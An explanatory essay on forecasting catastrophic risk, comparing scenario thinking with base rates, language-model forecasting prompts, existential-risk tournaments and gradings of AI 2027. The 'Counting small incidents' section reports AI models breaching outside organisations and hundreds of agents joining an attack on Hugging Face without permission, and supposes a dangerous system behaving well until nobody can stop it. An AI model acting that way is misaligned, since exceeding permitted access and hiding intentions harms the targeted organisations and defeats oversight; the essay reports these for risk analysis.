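To avoid this, a forecaster has to take probability from one outcome before giving it to another. Phadnis and colleagues had experts divide 100 points among investments, and she could do the same with outcomes. She should start with broad outcomes, such as Canada staying together or breaking up. If she lists nine ways for Canada to break up and one for it to survive, she may spread her points evenly and give survival only 10%.

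### Forty-five minutes of training

The closest comparison of scenario thinking with base rates comes from a forecasting tournament that began in 2011. IARPA, a research agency for American intelligence, had five university teams compete to predict world events. One team, the Good Judgment Project, randomly assigned volunteers to probability training, scenario training or no training (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014, *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*). Each course took about 45 minutes.

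Probability training taught people to consider reference classes, average estimates from polls, models and experts, and avoid errors such as overconfidence and neglecting base rates. Scenario training taught them to imagine new futures, consider more possibilities and use decision trees (diagrams of how events could branch). It also taught them to avoid mistakes close to those Tetlock's experts made: predicting too much change, writing incoherent scenarios, and giving competing outcomes probabilities that total more than 100%.

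In the first year, 1,593 people gave probabilities for questions such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office as Italy's prime minister before 1 January 2012. Some worked alone, some worked alone but could see what others thought, and some worked in teams. The table shows the average of the published scores for each arrangement, for questions open at least a month. These are Brier scores on the scale from 0 to 2, where lower is better. Always answering 50% to a yes-or-no question would score 0.5.

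| When people made the forecast | No training | Scenario training | Probability training |
|---|---|---|---|
| First week of the question | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.37 |
| Middle two weeks | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.33 |
| Last week | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.24 |

Across all forecasts, people with scenario training were more accurate than people with none, and people with probability training were more accurate still. Both differences were statistically significant but modest. On yes-or-no questions, the first-week scores were equivalent to always giving the outcome that happened a probability of 54% for people with no training, 56% for those with scenario training and 57% for those with probability training.

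Scenario training seems to have helped mainly in the first week, while probability training helped throughout. This would make sense if scenario training helped forecasters think of possibilities before everyone learned of them from the news. The researchers didn't test whether the two kinds of training differed in this way, so the pattern is only suggestive.

The experiment compared two packages of advice, so it can't show how much of the advantage came from base rates rather than from averaging estimates or the warning about overconfidence. It also didn't test the effect of writing one long, vivid story about a disaster, since the scenario course taught people to compare several futures and check their arithmetic. But it is much better evidence on accuracy than Tetlock's earlier exercises, because it used random assignment and 85 questions with known answers.

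For the second year, Mellers and her team kept the approaches that had worked best, so they dropped scenario training and compared probability training with no training. Probability training again improved accuracy, even though some people in the untrained group had taken scenario training the year before, which made a difference harder to find. *Developing expert political judgment* (2016) reports that training improved Brier scores by 6% to 11% over the four years of the tournament. Collins, in *Better forecasting*, gives a gain of around 10% for both kinds of training, but the direct comparison in the first year favoured probability training.

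The tournament's winners kept scenario thinking in their training. In one module, they taught forecasters to consider several reference classes before looking at the details of an event, and also to imagine possible futures and use decision trees (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019, *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments*).

### A fisherman and a shard of glass

A question from the tournament's first year shows how forecasters who rely on a base rate can be badly wrong. On 1 September 2011, the tournament asked whether a clash involving government forces in the South or East China Sea would kill at least one civilian by the end of the year. The best forecasters started at about 20%, roughly the share of past four-month periods with such a clash, and lowered their estimates as weeks passed without one. On 11 December, a Chinese fisherman caught fishing illegally in South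 Korean waters stabbed a coast guard officer to death with a piece of broken glass.

Trained teams scored 1.44 on this question and untrained people working alone scored 1.31, equivalent to steady estimates of about 15% and 19%. One miss doesn't show that training made forecasts worse. It is also doubtful that a scenario would have helped. A writer imagining a deadly clash in those waters would probably have thought of warships and missiles before a man with a shard of glass. But she might still have raised her estimate by remembering how many fishermen and coast guards meet there every week.

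The tournament's questions stayed open for 102 days on average, and the longest for 418. Scores on such questions could hardly reveal a serious error about a rare catastrophe. Suppose a disaster has a 1% chance of happening during a question, and a forecaster puts it at 0.1%. Her estimate is too low by a factor of ten, but on the scale from 0 to 2 it worsens her expected score by only

2 × (0.01 − 0.001)² ≈ 0.00016.

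In the last week, the gap between scenario and probability training was about 200 times as large. A course could make people far worse at judging rare disasters, and they could still win the tournament if it made them slightly better at predicting elections and resignations.

Tetlock found that people tend to overestimate the probability of change, so probability training that advises forecasters to stay close to past frequencies will usually improve their average score. The same advice could also lead them to discount a catastrophe without precedent.

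Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*, found that accuracy fell faster over time on topics where experts had no advantage over non-experts in short-range forecasts. They also considered how the two groups would have compared if history had gone differently. Supposing that Iran had acquired a nuclear bomb before 2022 increased the experts' advantage, but supposing that a nuclear war had occurred eliminated it, so a single catastrophe could reverse a conclusion based on decades of forecasts.

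### Prompts for language models

Researchers can easily repeat this kind of comparison with language models by giving the same model the same question with different instructions. In *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025) first tested 38 prompts on four models, using 100 yes-or-no questions that resolved in December 2024. In one prompt, they asked the model to start from the historical frequency of similar events and adjust for the specific case. In another, they asked it to imagine scenarios in which the event did or did not occur. In a "premortem" prompt, they asked it to look back from a year in the future and explain how the outcome had come about or failed to.

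The table shows how much some of the prompts changed the Brier score compared with a plain request for a probability. The scores are on the 0-to-1 scale, and a negative change means greater accuracy.

| Instruction to the model | Main analysis | Simpler analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Say in how many of 100 similar cases it would happen | −0.014 | −0.019 |
| Start from the base rate | −0.011 | −0.016 |
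| Look back from the future (premortem) | −0.008 | −0.013 |
| Imagine scenarios for and against | −0.007 | −0.012 |
| Use Bayesian reasoning | +0.030 | +0.025 |

In the main analysis, the only statistically significant effect in the table is that asking for Bayesian reasoning made forecasts less accurate. The simpler analysis found significant gains for the first two prompts, even after correcting for the number of prompts tested. But it didn't account for all the answers being about the same 100 questions, which makes chance differences look more reliable than they are. In both analyses, the prompts to start from a base rate and to imagine scenarios differed by only 0.004.

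In a second experiment, Schoenegger and colleagues tested combined prompts on six models. Combining the two base-rate prompts improved the score by 0.004 and combining the two scenario prompts worsened it by 0.004, but neither change was distinguishable from zero. Base-rate prompts also ranked above scenario prompts in the human experiment, but the differences here are too small to confirm that result. The models dated from 2024 and forecast poorly, with average scores of about 0.21 to 0.23, only slightly better than the 0.25 earned by always answering 50%, so stronger models may respond differently.

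Adding a detail to the question can have a much larger effect than changing the instructions. In *OptimismBench*, Cho and Koshiyama (2026) asked models for the probability of outcomes such as a new company's success, then added one favourable or unfavourable sentence, such as that the founder had ten years of industry experience or had never started a company. In tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, a favourable sentence raised estimates by 13 to 15 percentage points, and an unfavourable one lowered them by 7 to 10.

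These shifts aren't necessarily errors, since a founder's experience is evidence about whether her company will succeed. The companies were imaginary, so there were no actual outcomes to compare the estimates with.

Cho and Koshiyama's main measure is more informative about coherence. They asked each model separately for the chance of success and the chance of failure, and calculated

skew = P(success) − (100 − P(failure)).

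The skew, which they interpreted as optimism when it was positive, equals the sum of the two probabilities minus 100, so it measures how far the total is from 100%. A model that always gives success a 90% chance and failure a 10% chance has a skew of zero, even if success is unlikely. On this reading, 14 of the 16 models tested made the same mistake as Tetlock's experts, but to a lesser degree, with average totals between about 104% and 117%. The other two, both from Anthropic, had average totals below 100%.

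The skew vanished when a question stated the base rate, for example that a programme accepts 25% of applicants. All the models then repeated the figure, and their totals came to exactly 100%. This was an easy test, however, because the models only had to copy the right number, which someone had already chosen. The base-rate prompt that Schoenegger and colleagues used was harder in this respect, because the model had to select similar past events itself.

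## Which base rates fit a technology without precedent, and how forecasts have scored

The language models in *OptimismBench* gave coherent answers once the question included a base rate. Nobody can state the base rate for a catastrophe caused by a new technology, so a forecaster has to choose which past cases to count. Several choices usually look reasonable, and they lead to different estimates. Philosophers call this the reference-class problem.

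Maria could count all weekday trains, only those on snowy mornings, or only those on snowy mornings with a new driver. Each class resembles today's train more closely than the one before but contains fewer cases. The narrowest possible class contains only today's train, which has no record. The rules of probability don't determine which class Maria should use.

People who disagree about a technology can each pick the reference class that suits them. Someone who expects AI to be harmless can count inventions that people feared needlessly, while someone who expects a disaster can count species that died out after a more intelligent species arrived. Both comparisons have some merit, and counting more carefully won't settle which is better.

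### When the event has never happened

Dividing the number of events by the number of years gives an annual chance of zero for nuclear use in war, if the count runs from 1946 to 2025. Zero can't be right, because several states still own nuclear weapons. A forecaster can avoid it by starting with a prior, a spread of belief over the possible values of the annual chance, and revising it with Bayes' theorem. For a convenient family of priors, the estimate for the next year is

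(s + a) / (n + a + b).

Here *n* is the number of years in the record and *s* is the number in which the event happened. The values *a* and *b* come from the prior, which has the same effect as earlier data in which the event happened in *a* years and did not happen in *b* years. Laplace's rule sets both to 1, which treats every annual chance from 0% to 100% as equally likely before any data are seen. The Jeffreys prior sets both to ½, which gives more weight to chances near 0% and 100%.

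| Record | Simple frequency | Laplace's rule | Jeffreys prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 cancellations in 200 trains | 5% | 5.4% | 5.2% |
| No nuclear use in 80 years, 1946–2025 | 0% | 1.2% | 0.6% |
| One year of nuclear use in 81, 1945–2025 | 1.2% | 2.4% | 1.8% |
| No event in 2 years | 0% | 25% | 17% |

Maria can ignore the choice of prior because she has data on 200 trains. For nuclear use, however, the choice matters: the 80-year record gives about an 11% chance over the next ten years under Laplace's rule and 6% under the Jeffreys prior. Starting the count one year earlier doubles or triples the estimate.

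After only two years without the event, the estimate comes almost entirely from the prior. It also depends on the unit of time. Laplace's rule gives a 25% chance of the event in the next twelve months if the forecaster counts in years, and 32% if she counts in months. Neither figure is sensible for a catastrophe, because few people would give a new kitchen appliance a one-in-four chance of causing one next year. The figures are this high because Laplace's rule starts from a 50% chance.

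She could start lower, for example with a = 1 and b = 999, which means a chance of 1 in 1,000. Her estimate would be 1 in 1,002 after two quiet years and still 1 in 1,080 after eighty. She can't tell from a short record whether 50% or 0.1% was the better starting point, so she needs a reason from outside the record to choose between them.

These rules also assume the chance stays the same from year to year. Only one state had nuclear weapons in 1946, and AI systems can change greatly within months, so the early years of either technology may be a poor guide to the later ones.

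### What survivors cannot count

Extinction raises another difficulty, because only survivors can count past cases. If 1,000 inhabited planets each had a 50% chance of losing their inhabitants in the next century, about 500 would still have historians a hundred years later, and those historians would all count one century and no extinctions on their own planet. If the chance were 1%, about 990 planets would still have historians, and they would also count no extinctions, so the count would be the same whatever the risk was.

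Some philosophers reply that a historian who finds herself alive should still lean towards the lower risk, since her survival would be more likely if the risk were low. Others think she has learned nothing, because she could not have observed anything else. Either way, she shouldn't put her count of zero catastrophes into Laplace's rule as if it were a count of trains.

Survivorship bias is a much smaller problem for disasters that leave most people alive. If a submarine had fired one nuclear torpedo in 1970, billions of people would have survived to record it, so the eighty-year record is fair evidence about the risk of limited nuclear use. It is weaker evidence about the risk of a war that would kill everyone, because no one would be left to record it.

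### Reference classes for artificial intelligence

Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, estimated the risk of extinction from natural causes, such as asteroids and volcanoes, using the fact that our species has survived for at least 200,000 years. If the annual chance of extinction is μ, the chance of surviving T years is e^(−μT). At an annual chance of 1 in 87,000, humans would have had about a 10% chance of surviving 200,000 years. At 1 in 14,000, the chance would have been less than one in a million. They concluded that the natural rate is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 a year and probably below 1 in 87,000.

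"An Upper Bound for the Background Rate of Human Extinction" estimates that the chance of human extinction from natural causes is likely below 1 in 87,000 a year, or about 0.09% over 75 years. The paper argues that survivorship bias is unlikely to change this limit much, partly because the limit agrees with the extinction rates of other mammals, whose extinctions humans can observe. It also warns that its method gives no such guarantee for dangers that our ancestors did not face. Using 0.09% as the risk from AI therefore assumes that AI adds no new danger, which is the point in dispute.

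Another possible class is general-purpose technologies, such as writing and electricity, which spread through the whole economy. Suppose a forecaster lists 24 of them. None has ended humanity, so Laplace's rule gives the next one a 3.8% chance of doing so, and the Jeffreys prior gives it 2%. The zero is suspect because no one would be alive to count an extinction if one had happened. The list also mixes technologies that could never have killed everyone with some that perhaps could. If she instead counts only technologies that could plausibly kill billions of people, and lists nuclear weapons and engineered viruses, she has two cases without an extinction, and her estimates rise to 25% and 17%.

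Tom Davidson, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, asked a narrower question in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021). He wanted to know when someone would build AI that can do any intellectual task a person can, judging only from how long people had tried and failed. He started the clock in 1956, when AI became a research field, and looked at how often researchers reach other ambitious goals, such as proving famous mathematical conjectures. In his main version, the chance in the first year is about 1 in 300. After n years of failure, the chance in the next year is

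1 / (300 + n).

After 64 failed years, the chance is 1 in 364 for the next year and about 4% over the next sixteen years. Davidson also tried counting research effort and computing power instead of years. Both have grown quickly, so recent failures and future attempts count for more. Combining the versions, he put the chance at about 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100.

These are chances that the technology will arrive, so a forecaster still has to estimate the chance of a catastrophe if it arrives. The table uses invented values of 10% and 50%.

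| Reference class | Estimated risk | What using it for AI assumes |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000 years of human survival | Probably below 0.09% over 75 years | AI adds no danger that early humans did not face |
| 24 general-purpose technologies | 2% to 4% | AI is about as dangerous as the average one |
| Two technologies that could kill billions | 17% to 25% | AI belongs with weapons, and two cases are enough |
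| Davidson's prior, with a 10% to 50% chance of catastrophe after arrival | 2% to 10% by 2100 | Past failures are a fair guide to when AI will succeed |

The highest figure is nearly 300 times the lowest. Averaging the figures would not help much, because the average depends on which reference classes someone put on the list. To justify preferring one class, a forecaster needs an argument about how AI could do harm, which the counts don't provide.

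Davidson's prior also deliberately ignored how well existing AI systems work. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) cites a later toy model of his that starts from recent progress. The model predicts superintelligence in around a year if AI can keep speeding up its own development through better software alone. That is a big assumption, but the contrast shows how much a forecaster leaves out by using only the record of past failures.

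### Counting small incidents

AI now has its own record of small failures. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured tests. In August, METR reported that about 700 OpenAI agents had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A forecaster could count the second case as one attack or as 700 agents acting without permission, so she faces the reference-class problem again before she can calculate a rate.

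Suppose she settles on ten incidents a year that each do at least $1 million of damage. She wants to know how often to expect one that does $1 trillion of damage, the threshold in Carlsmith's fourth premise. To estimate that, she needs to know how quickly larger incidents become rarer, which she can't determine from ten small incidents. If the chance that damage exceeds x million dollars falls in proportion to 1/x, she should expect a trillion-dollar incident once in 100,000 years, but if it falls in proportion to 1/√x, she should expect one every 100 years.

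Either curve assumes that large incidents come about the same way as small ones, only less often. The estimate would be too high if small incidents lead developers and governments to add safeguards. It would be too low if a dangerous system behaves well until nobody can stop it, because that system would add no incidents to the count before then.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median superforecaster gave 70% and the general public 35%. Experts and superforecasters thought a catastrophe that killed a tenth of humanity was much less likely, and some of them expected warning events to lead to protective rules before such a catastrophe could happen.

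### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022, the institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament to test whether argument could narrow such disagreements. The 169 participants, who were superforecasters and experts, first made forecasts alone. They then discussed them within their own group, then in mixed teams, and finally saw another team's reasoning. They could earn money for accurate forecasts and for explanations that improved other people's forecasts.

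Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* describes a plan to combine experts' knowledge with superforecasters' skill at prediction to produce estimates that both groups could accept. But the groups' median forecasts remained far apart. A catastrophe here means the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years.

| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
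| Human extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 2.1% | 12% |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |

Participants who gave AI a low chance of causing extinction argued that killing everyone would be extremely hard, since people live in remote places and can take shelter. They also doubted that an AI would have a reason to try, and expected governments to step in after earlier harm. Those who gave it a high chance worried that a powerful AI with the wrong goals would treat people as an obstacle, and that competing companies would release systems they did not understand.

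The people most and least worried about AI largely agreed about 45 nearer-term developments. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* observed that the two sides mostly differed over whether to reason from the details of AI or from the record of other technologies. If that is right, better short-range forecasts of AI would not have resolved their disagreement.

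Karger (2023), in *Forecasting existential risks*, reported that participants converged very little, even after debating for months and exchanging millions of words. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, also found that neither side materially moved the other. They suggested that people may have looked for support for their existing beliefs, since nobody would soon prove them wrong about 2100.

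The format may have made persuasion harder too. Participants recalled waiting more than a week for mostly anonymous teammates to reply to written comments, and 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. One participant had wanted to discuss the disagreements in depth on calls. The later collaboration described in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* gave people more chance to discuss their disagreements in depth, but they still did not converge.

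The experts' figures may not represent experts in general. About 42% of the experts, and 9% of the superforecasters, had attended an effective altruism meetup, and many people in that movement worry about extinction. People who rated the risk from AI as high also tended to do so for engineered diseases and nuclear weapons. Virology and AI have little technical knowledge in common, so this pattern suggests that a general sense of how dangerous the world is affected many of the answers.

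The format of a probability question can affect the answer even more than who answers it. In a separate survey of the public, people gave extinction risks about a million times lower when they answered in odds, such as 1 in 1,000, than when they answered in percentages. A change of that size would turn 5% into 1 in 20 million. An employee of the institute thought the tournament's participants were less prone to this, because most experts already had views and superforecasters are used to probabilities. But even an effect a thousand times weaker would be larger than the roughly eightfold gap between 0.38% and 3%.

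### How the tournament's near-term forecasts scored

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, superforecasters and experts performed about equally well overall. Both did far better than educated members of the public.

Both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more so. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that both groups had assigned to the actual outcomes. MATH tests mathematics, MMLU tests general knowledge, and QuALITY tests reading.

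| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts gave each result two to four times the probability that the other forecasters did. If the four results were independent, the experts' probability for the whole set would be about 65 times as high, which would be strong evidence that they understood AI progress better. But all four results came from the same improvement in language models, so they count as little more than one observation.

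The experts also expected fast progress in green technology, but this time they were wrong. They forecast that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters forecast $4.50, but it cost $7.50.

Individual forecasters, including the superforecasters, failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Both rules did well because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that move slowly. The median of everyone's forecasts was much better than a typical individual's forecast and may have beaten the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule.

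A rule that always predicts no change will miss every unprecedented catastrophe, so its success here is weak evidence about how to forecast one. Extending past trends predicts AI test scores better, but there is no obvious way to extend a trend in test scores to a forecast of extinction.

### Grading *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, a scenario from the AI Futures Project, made dated predictions. In early 2026, the group's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* compared them with the events of 2025. It found that progress on measurable quantities ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and that most of the descriptive predictions were on schedule. A pace of 50% would mean that progress the scenario places in six months takes twelve in reality.

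The story begins in April 2025, and its rapid takeoff starts about 21 months later, at the start of 2027. At 65% of that pace, the same events would take 32 months, and the takeoff would start at the end of 2027. After allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, the authors expected the takeoff to start in mid-2028.

Some predictions were much more accurate than others. In the story, AI solved 85% of the problems on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, by mid-2025, but the best actual system solved 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion by October, four months later than predicted.

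The 65% depends on several choices by the scenario's writers. They averaged across categories of prediction and got between 58% and 66%. Averaging the individual predictions would have given a mean of 75%, but they thought this gave too much weight to computing power, the subject of seven of the fifteen. METR's measurements of how long a task AI can complete were at 66% of the pace in the writers' published graph and 104% of the pace their model implied, because the graph contained an error. The writers had also lowered their estimate of how much AI was speeding up research when the story began, which reduced their score for that prediction. In a discussion at Second Thoughts, one of the graders explained that this reflected a change of mind about the starting level more than slower growth.

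The authors disclosed these choices, which most forecasters don't do, but an independent grader might have chosen differently. A grader might also have given no credit for descriptions that were already true when the story came out, such as companies writing documents to guide their models' behaviour, which the authors called an easy prediction.

Their assessment of the pace of AI progress rose during 2026. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that AI had improved at programming faster than they expected. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) estimated that events were moving at 70% to 90% of the story's pace.

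On 5 November, METR released a report by four researchers who had spent 11 weeks at Anthropic. They estimated that the company was making progress about twice as fast as in earlier years, and that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was therefore speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which put the real world five months ahead of *AI 2027* on this measure. Less than three months earlier, such a speed-up had less than a 4% chance even in their most aggressive model. All of them now expect AI to outperform the best human AI researchers in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down.

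There is little public evidence for this revision. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reported that Anthropic redacted the most important data, saying it could help competitors. METR would not have been surprised by any speed-up from 1.3 to 3 times. If the speed-up were 1.3 times and AI were responsible for 80% of it, the speed-up due to AI would be only about 1.2 times, which would hardly have surprised the forecasters.

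Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, graded the same scenario the same month and reached almost the opposite verdict. He used figures from OpenAI and Google on the tasks their own researchers give to AI. The systems succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after he adjusted OpenAI's figure for impossible or ambiguous requests. *AI 2027* implied tasks more than 100 times as long. *AI 2027* had warned that real work might differ from METR's tests, but Naam found a growing gap, already much larger than the tenfold one people expected.

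Both gradings could be right, because a scenario makes many claims. A company might speed up its research considerably by giving AI thousands of ten-minute tasks, even if AI can't finish a month-long project. A grader who measures the speed of research could then give the scenario a very different mark from one who measures the length of the tasks AI can finish.

### Comparing scenarios with panels

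AI progress was somewhat slower than *AI 2027* predicted and much faster than the tournament's panels expected. This does not show that the detailed scenario was the better forecast, because the panels made their forecasts in 2022, before ChatGPT, and the scenario came out in April 2025, when the rapid progress was plain. *AI 2027* also describes a single storyline without giving a probability for each prediction, so nobody can calculate a Brier score for it.

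A fairer comparison is with people who made forecasts at about the same time. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes a survey of 421 people, recruited largely through a newsletter about AI, who predicted where AI would stand at the end of 2025. Their median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the best score was 40.7%. They overestimated the result on SWE-bench Verified, as *AI 2027* did, expecting 88% when it was 80.9%. They underestimated the result on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, expecting 62% when AI reached 82%. They also expected three leading companies to have a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, about half the actual $30.4 billion.

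On this evidence, *AI 2027* predicted benchmark results about as well as a crowd that wrote no shared scenario. But the crowd was unusual. Half of its members expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030, so its success can't show how a more sceptical group would have done. The organisation behind *AI 2027* also helped to write the analysis.

People are more likely to remember scenarios that come true, and they remember Kokotajlo's earlier scenario from 2021, *What 2026 Looks Like*, because it did well. Astral Codex Ten recalled that he "got it all right" before listing some misses. He had expected American limits on chip exports to China in mid-2024, but they came in late 2022, and he predicted a rise in AI propaganda that did not happen. It was still an impressive forecast.

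Suppose 100 people each publish a scenario that has a 5% chance of turning out mostly right. The chance that at least one will is more than 99%, and its author will look gifted even if all of them were guessing. To judge the method, a reader would need to see the other 99 scenarios too. *2025 in AI predictions* collects some of the misses, including Elon Musk's claim that AI would probably be smarter than any single human by 2025, and one forecaster's 60% chance that an AI model would solve one of the million-dollar Millennium Prize problems that year. *AI 2027* is a better test of Kokotajlo's skill than his earlier scenario, because thousands of people were arguing about it before anyone knew how it would turn out.

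### What capability scores leave open

These gradings mostly concern what AI can do. A forecast of catastrophe also depends on whether people can control it, how they respond to early accidents, and whether a failure could spread to everyone. A reader of *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* pointed out that test scores and revenue are easy to grade, but nobody can grade the claim that a model has safe goals until something goes badly wrong.

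Suppose a superforecaster reached her 0.38% by giving powerful AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2100, and extinction a 0.76% chance if it does. The Olympiad result then convinces her that powerful AI is certain to arrive. Her estimate doubles to 0.76%, which is still about a quarter of the experts' 3%. To raise it further, she would have to change her mind about what happens after the AI arrives, and a mathematics test gives no direct evidence about that.

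In the tournament, forecasters' short-range accuracy had almost no correlation with their beliefs about any of the long-term risks, though the 38 questions were too few and too similar to rule out a connection. In Epoch AI's survey, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 and people who expected them later made about equally accurate forecasts for 2025. Another group of the tournament's questions resolves in 2030. One of them, again about what AI can do, asks whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

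## How to combine scenarios with base rates

The question about Nick Bostrom will be easy to settle in 2030, but the answer will give a forecaster little evidence about whether AI will kill a large part of humanity. To use scenarios and base rates together, she needs events that she can check soon and that also give evidence about the catastrophe. She also needs a way to assign a probability to a scenario without being swayed by how vivid it is. Researchers have published several procedures for this since 2020.

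### Clusters of short-term questions

In *A Better Crystal Ball*, first published in Foreign Affairs in October 2020, Scoblic and Tetlock (2021) proposed tying each scenario to a cluster of short-term questions. They thought scenarios gave officials too wide a view and forecasts too narrow a one. The US Navy can't decide what to build from scenarios in which China dominates, stagnates or collapses by 2050, or from the probability of one skirmish before December.

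Their example began with four RAND scenarios for China in 2050. For "Triumphant China", they suggested asking whether China would control Itu Aba, an island that Taiwan holds in the South China Sea, at the end of 2020. Other questions were whether China's economy would grow by more than 10% in 2023, and when its state television network would have more viewers in Africa than Voice of America. Each question had to pass a "clairvoyance test", meaning that someone who could see the future could answer it without asking what it meant, which rules out questions such as "Will China threaten American interests?"

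Forecasters use the term "signpost" for an observable near-term event that is more likely if a scenario is unfolding than if it is not. Wording signposts precisely stops an analyst who believes in a scenario from counting every ambiguous event in its favour, and using a varied set keeps one dramatic event from determining the conclusion. Officials can also act on a change in a forecast before any event has happened, for example when forecasters raise the chance that China will take the island from 10% to 20%.

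Some questions in a cluster are much more useful than others. Suppose China's economy had a 3% chance of growing by more than 10% in 2023 if the country was on its way to triumph, and a 0.1% chance otherwise. The likelihood ratio, the first probability divided by the second, is 30, so such growth would have been strong evidence that China was on its way to triumph. But the economy grew by about 5%, as almost everyone expected. The likelihood ratio for growth of 10% or less is 0.97/0.999, or about 0.97, which hardly changes anyone's estimate.

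In 2026, RAND and the forecasting platform Metaculus set out a fuller procedure, integrated strategic forecasting. It has five steps, which the health ministry worried about engineered viruses could follow like this:

1. The project team and the officials who will use its work agree on the topic, the aims and the period.
2. Experts write scenarios, break them into drivers, subdrivers and signals, and turn the signals into questions. In Open Season, a driver might be access to equipment, a subdriver the price of DNA-making machines, and a signal the sale of a very cheap one. The question might be whether any company will sell a machine for less than $10,000 by the end of 2028.
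3. The team arranges the questions on a map that links each one to its signal and driver, and decides which matter most.
4. As the forecasts change, the team feeds the probabilities and the reasons for them back into the scenarios. If an answer contradicts one of its main assumptions, it reconsiders the assumption.
5. The team briefs the officials, in time for their planning cycle, and begins again.

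The last two steps keep the scenarios in use after the workshop. They also give the ministry a way to notice that Open Season has become more likely, which its original grid of four futures did not. The procedure still depends on the experts in step 2, because the team can't write a question about mosquitoes if nobody thinks of them.

In *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft*, Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro (2026) similarly recommend adding forecasting to scenario planning and other established techniques without replacing them. These are all proposals for organising the work. Scoblic and Tetlock's article does not report a trial of question clusters, and the developers of integrated strategic forecasting call their approach exploratory.

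### Choosing signposts by how much they would change

A team can write hundreds of questions about a scenario, so it needs a way to choose the ones worth a forecaster's time. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) introduces a method for doing this. A conditional tree is a diagram of events that shows how much each one would raise or lower the chance of a final outcome. In the paper's illustration, vaccination halves a person's chance of infection, and later exposure multiplies it by 3.5. If the chance started at 10%, it would fall to 5% after vaccination and rise to 17.5% after exposure.

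Between May 2022 and October 2023, the researchers interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Each person estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, then named plausible events that would change the estimate substantially. The researchers turned the answers into 75 questions with exact rules for deciding the result. One question is whether, by 2030, AI systems in any country will do something such as prevent at least 5% of voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election.

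Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how it would change their estimate of extinction. McCaslin and colleagues ranked the questions by value of information, which measures how much an answer would change a forecaster's estimate on average. There are several ways to calculate it. A simple one, for an event E and a catastrophe C, is

P(E) × |P(C | E) − P(C)| + P(not E) × |P(C | not E) − P(C)|.

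Here are two invented signposts for a forecaster who puts the chance of a catastrophe at 2%.

| Signpost | Chance of seeing it | Estimate if she sees it | Estimate if she doesn't | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An AI seizes control of a missile base | 1% | 30% | 1.7% | 0.6 points |
| Companies let AI agents run most of their computer systems | 40% | 3.5% | 1.0% | 1.2 points |

The dull signpost is twice as informative as the more vivid missile base because it has a real chance of happening. In each row, the two possible estimates, weighted by their chances, average to 2%. So if seeing a signpost would raise a forecaster's estimate, not seeing it must lower it. A forecaster who raises her estimate after every alarming event but never lowers it after a quiet year breaks this rule, and her estimate will climb higher the more signposts she watches.

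McCaslin and colleagues compared 13 questions from their interviews with ten of the most popular AI questions on forecasting platforms. They scored each question by how informative it was, with 100% for a question that would remove all uncertainty. The best interview question, about AI causing large-scale deaths and people failing to respond effectively, scored 6.34%, while the best platform question scored 0.28%. Among questions that resolve by 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative. However, the platforms had not chosen their questions for this purpose, and even the best question would leave nearly all of the uncertainty in place.

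This tested whether people expected the answers to change their minds. It could not show whether their new estimates would be more accurate, and it relied on eight forecasters, who had to judge some very small probabilities quickly. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) put ten of the questions to the public, but the first answers won't arrive until 2030.

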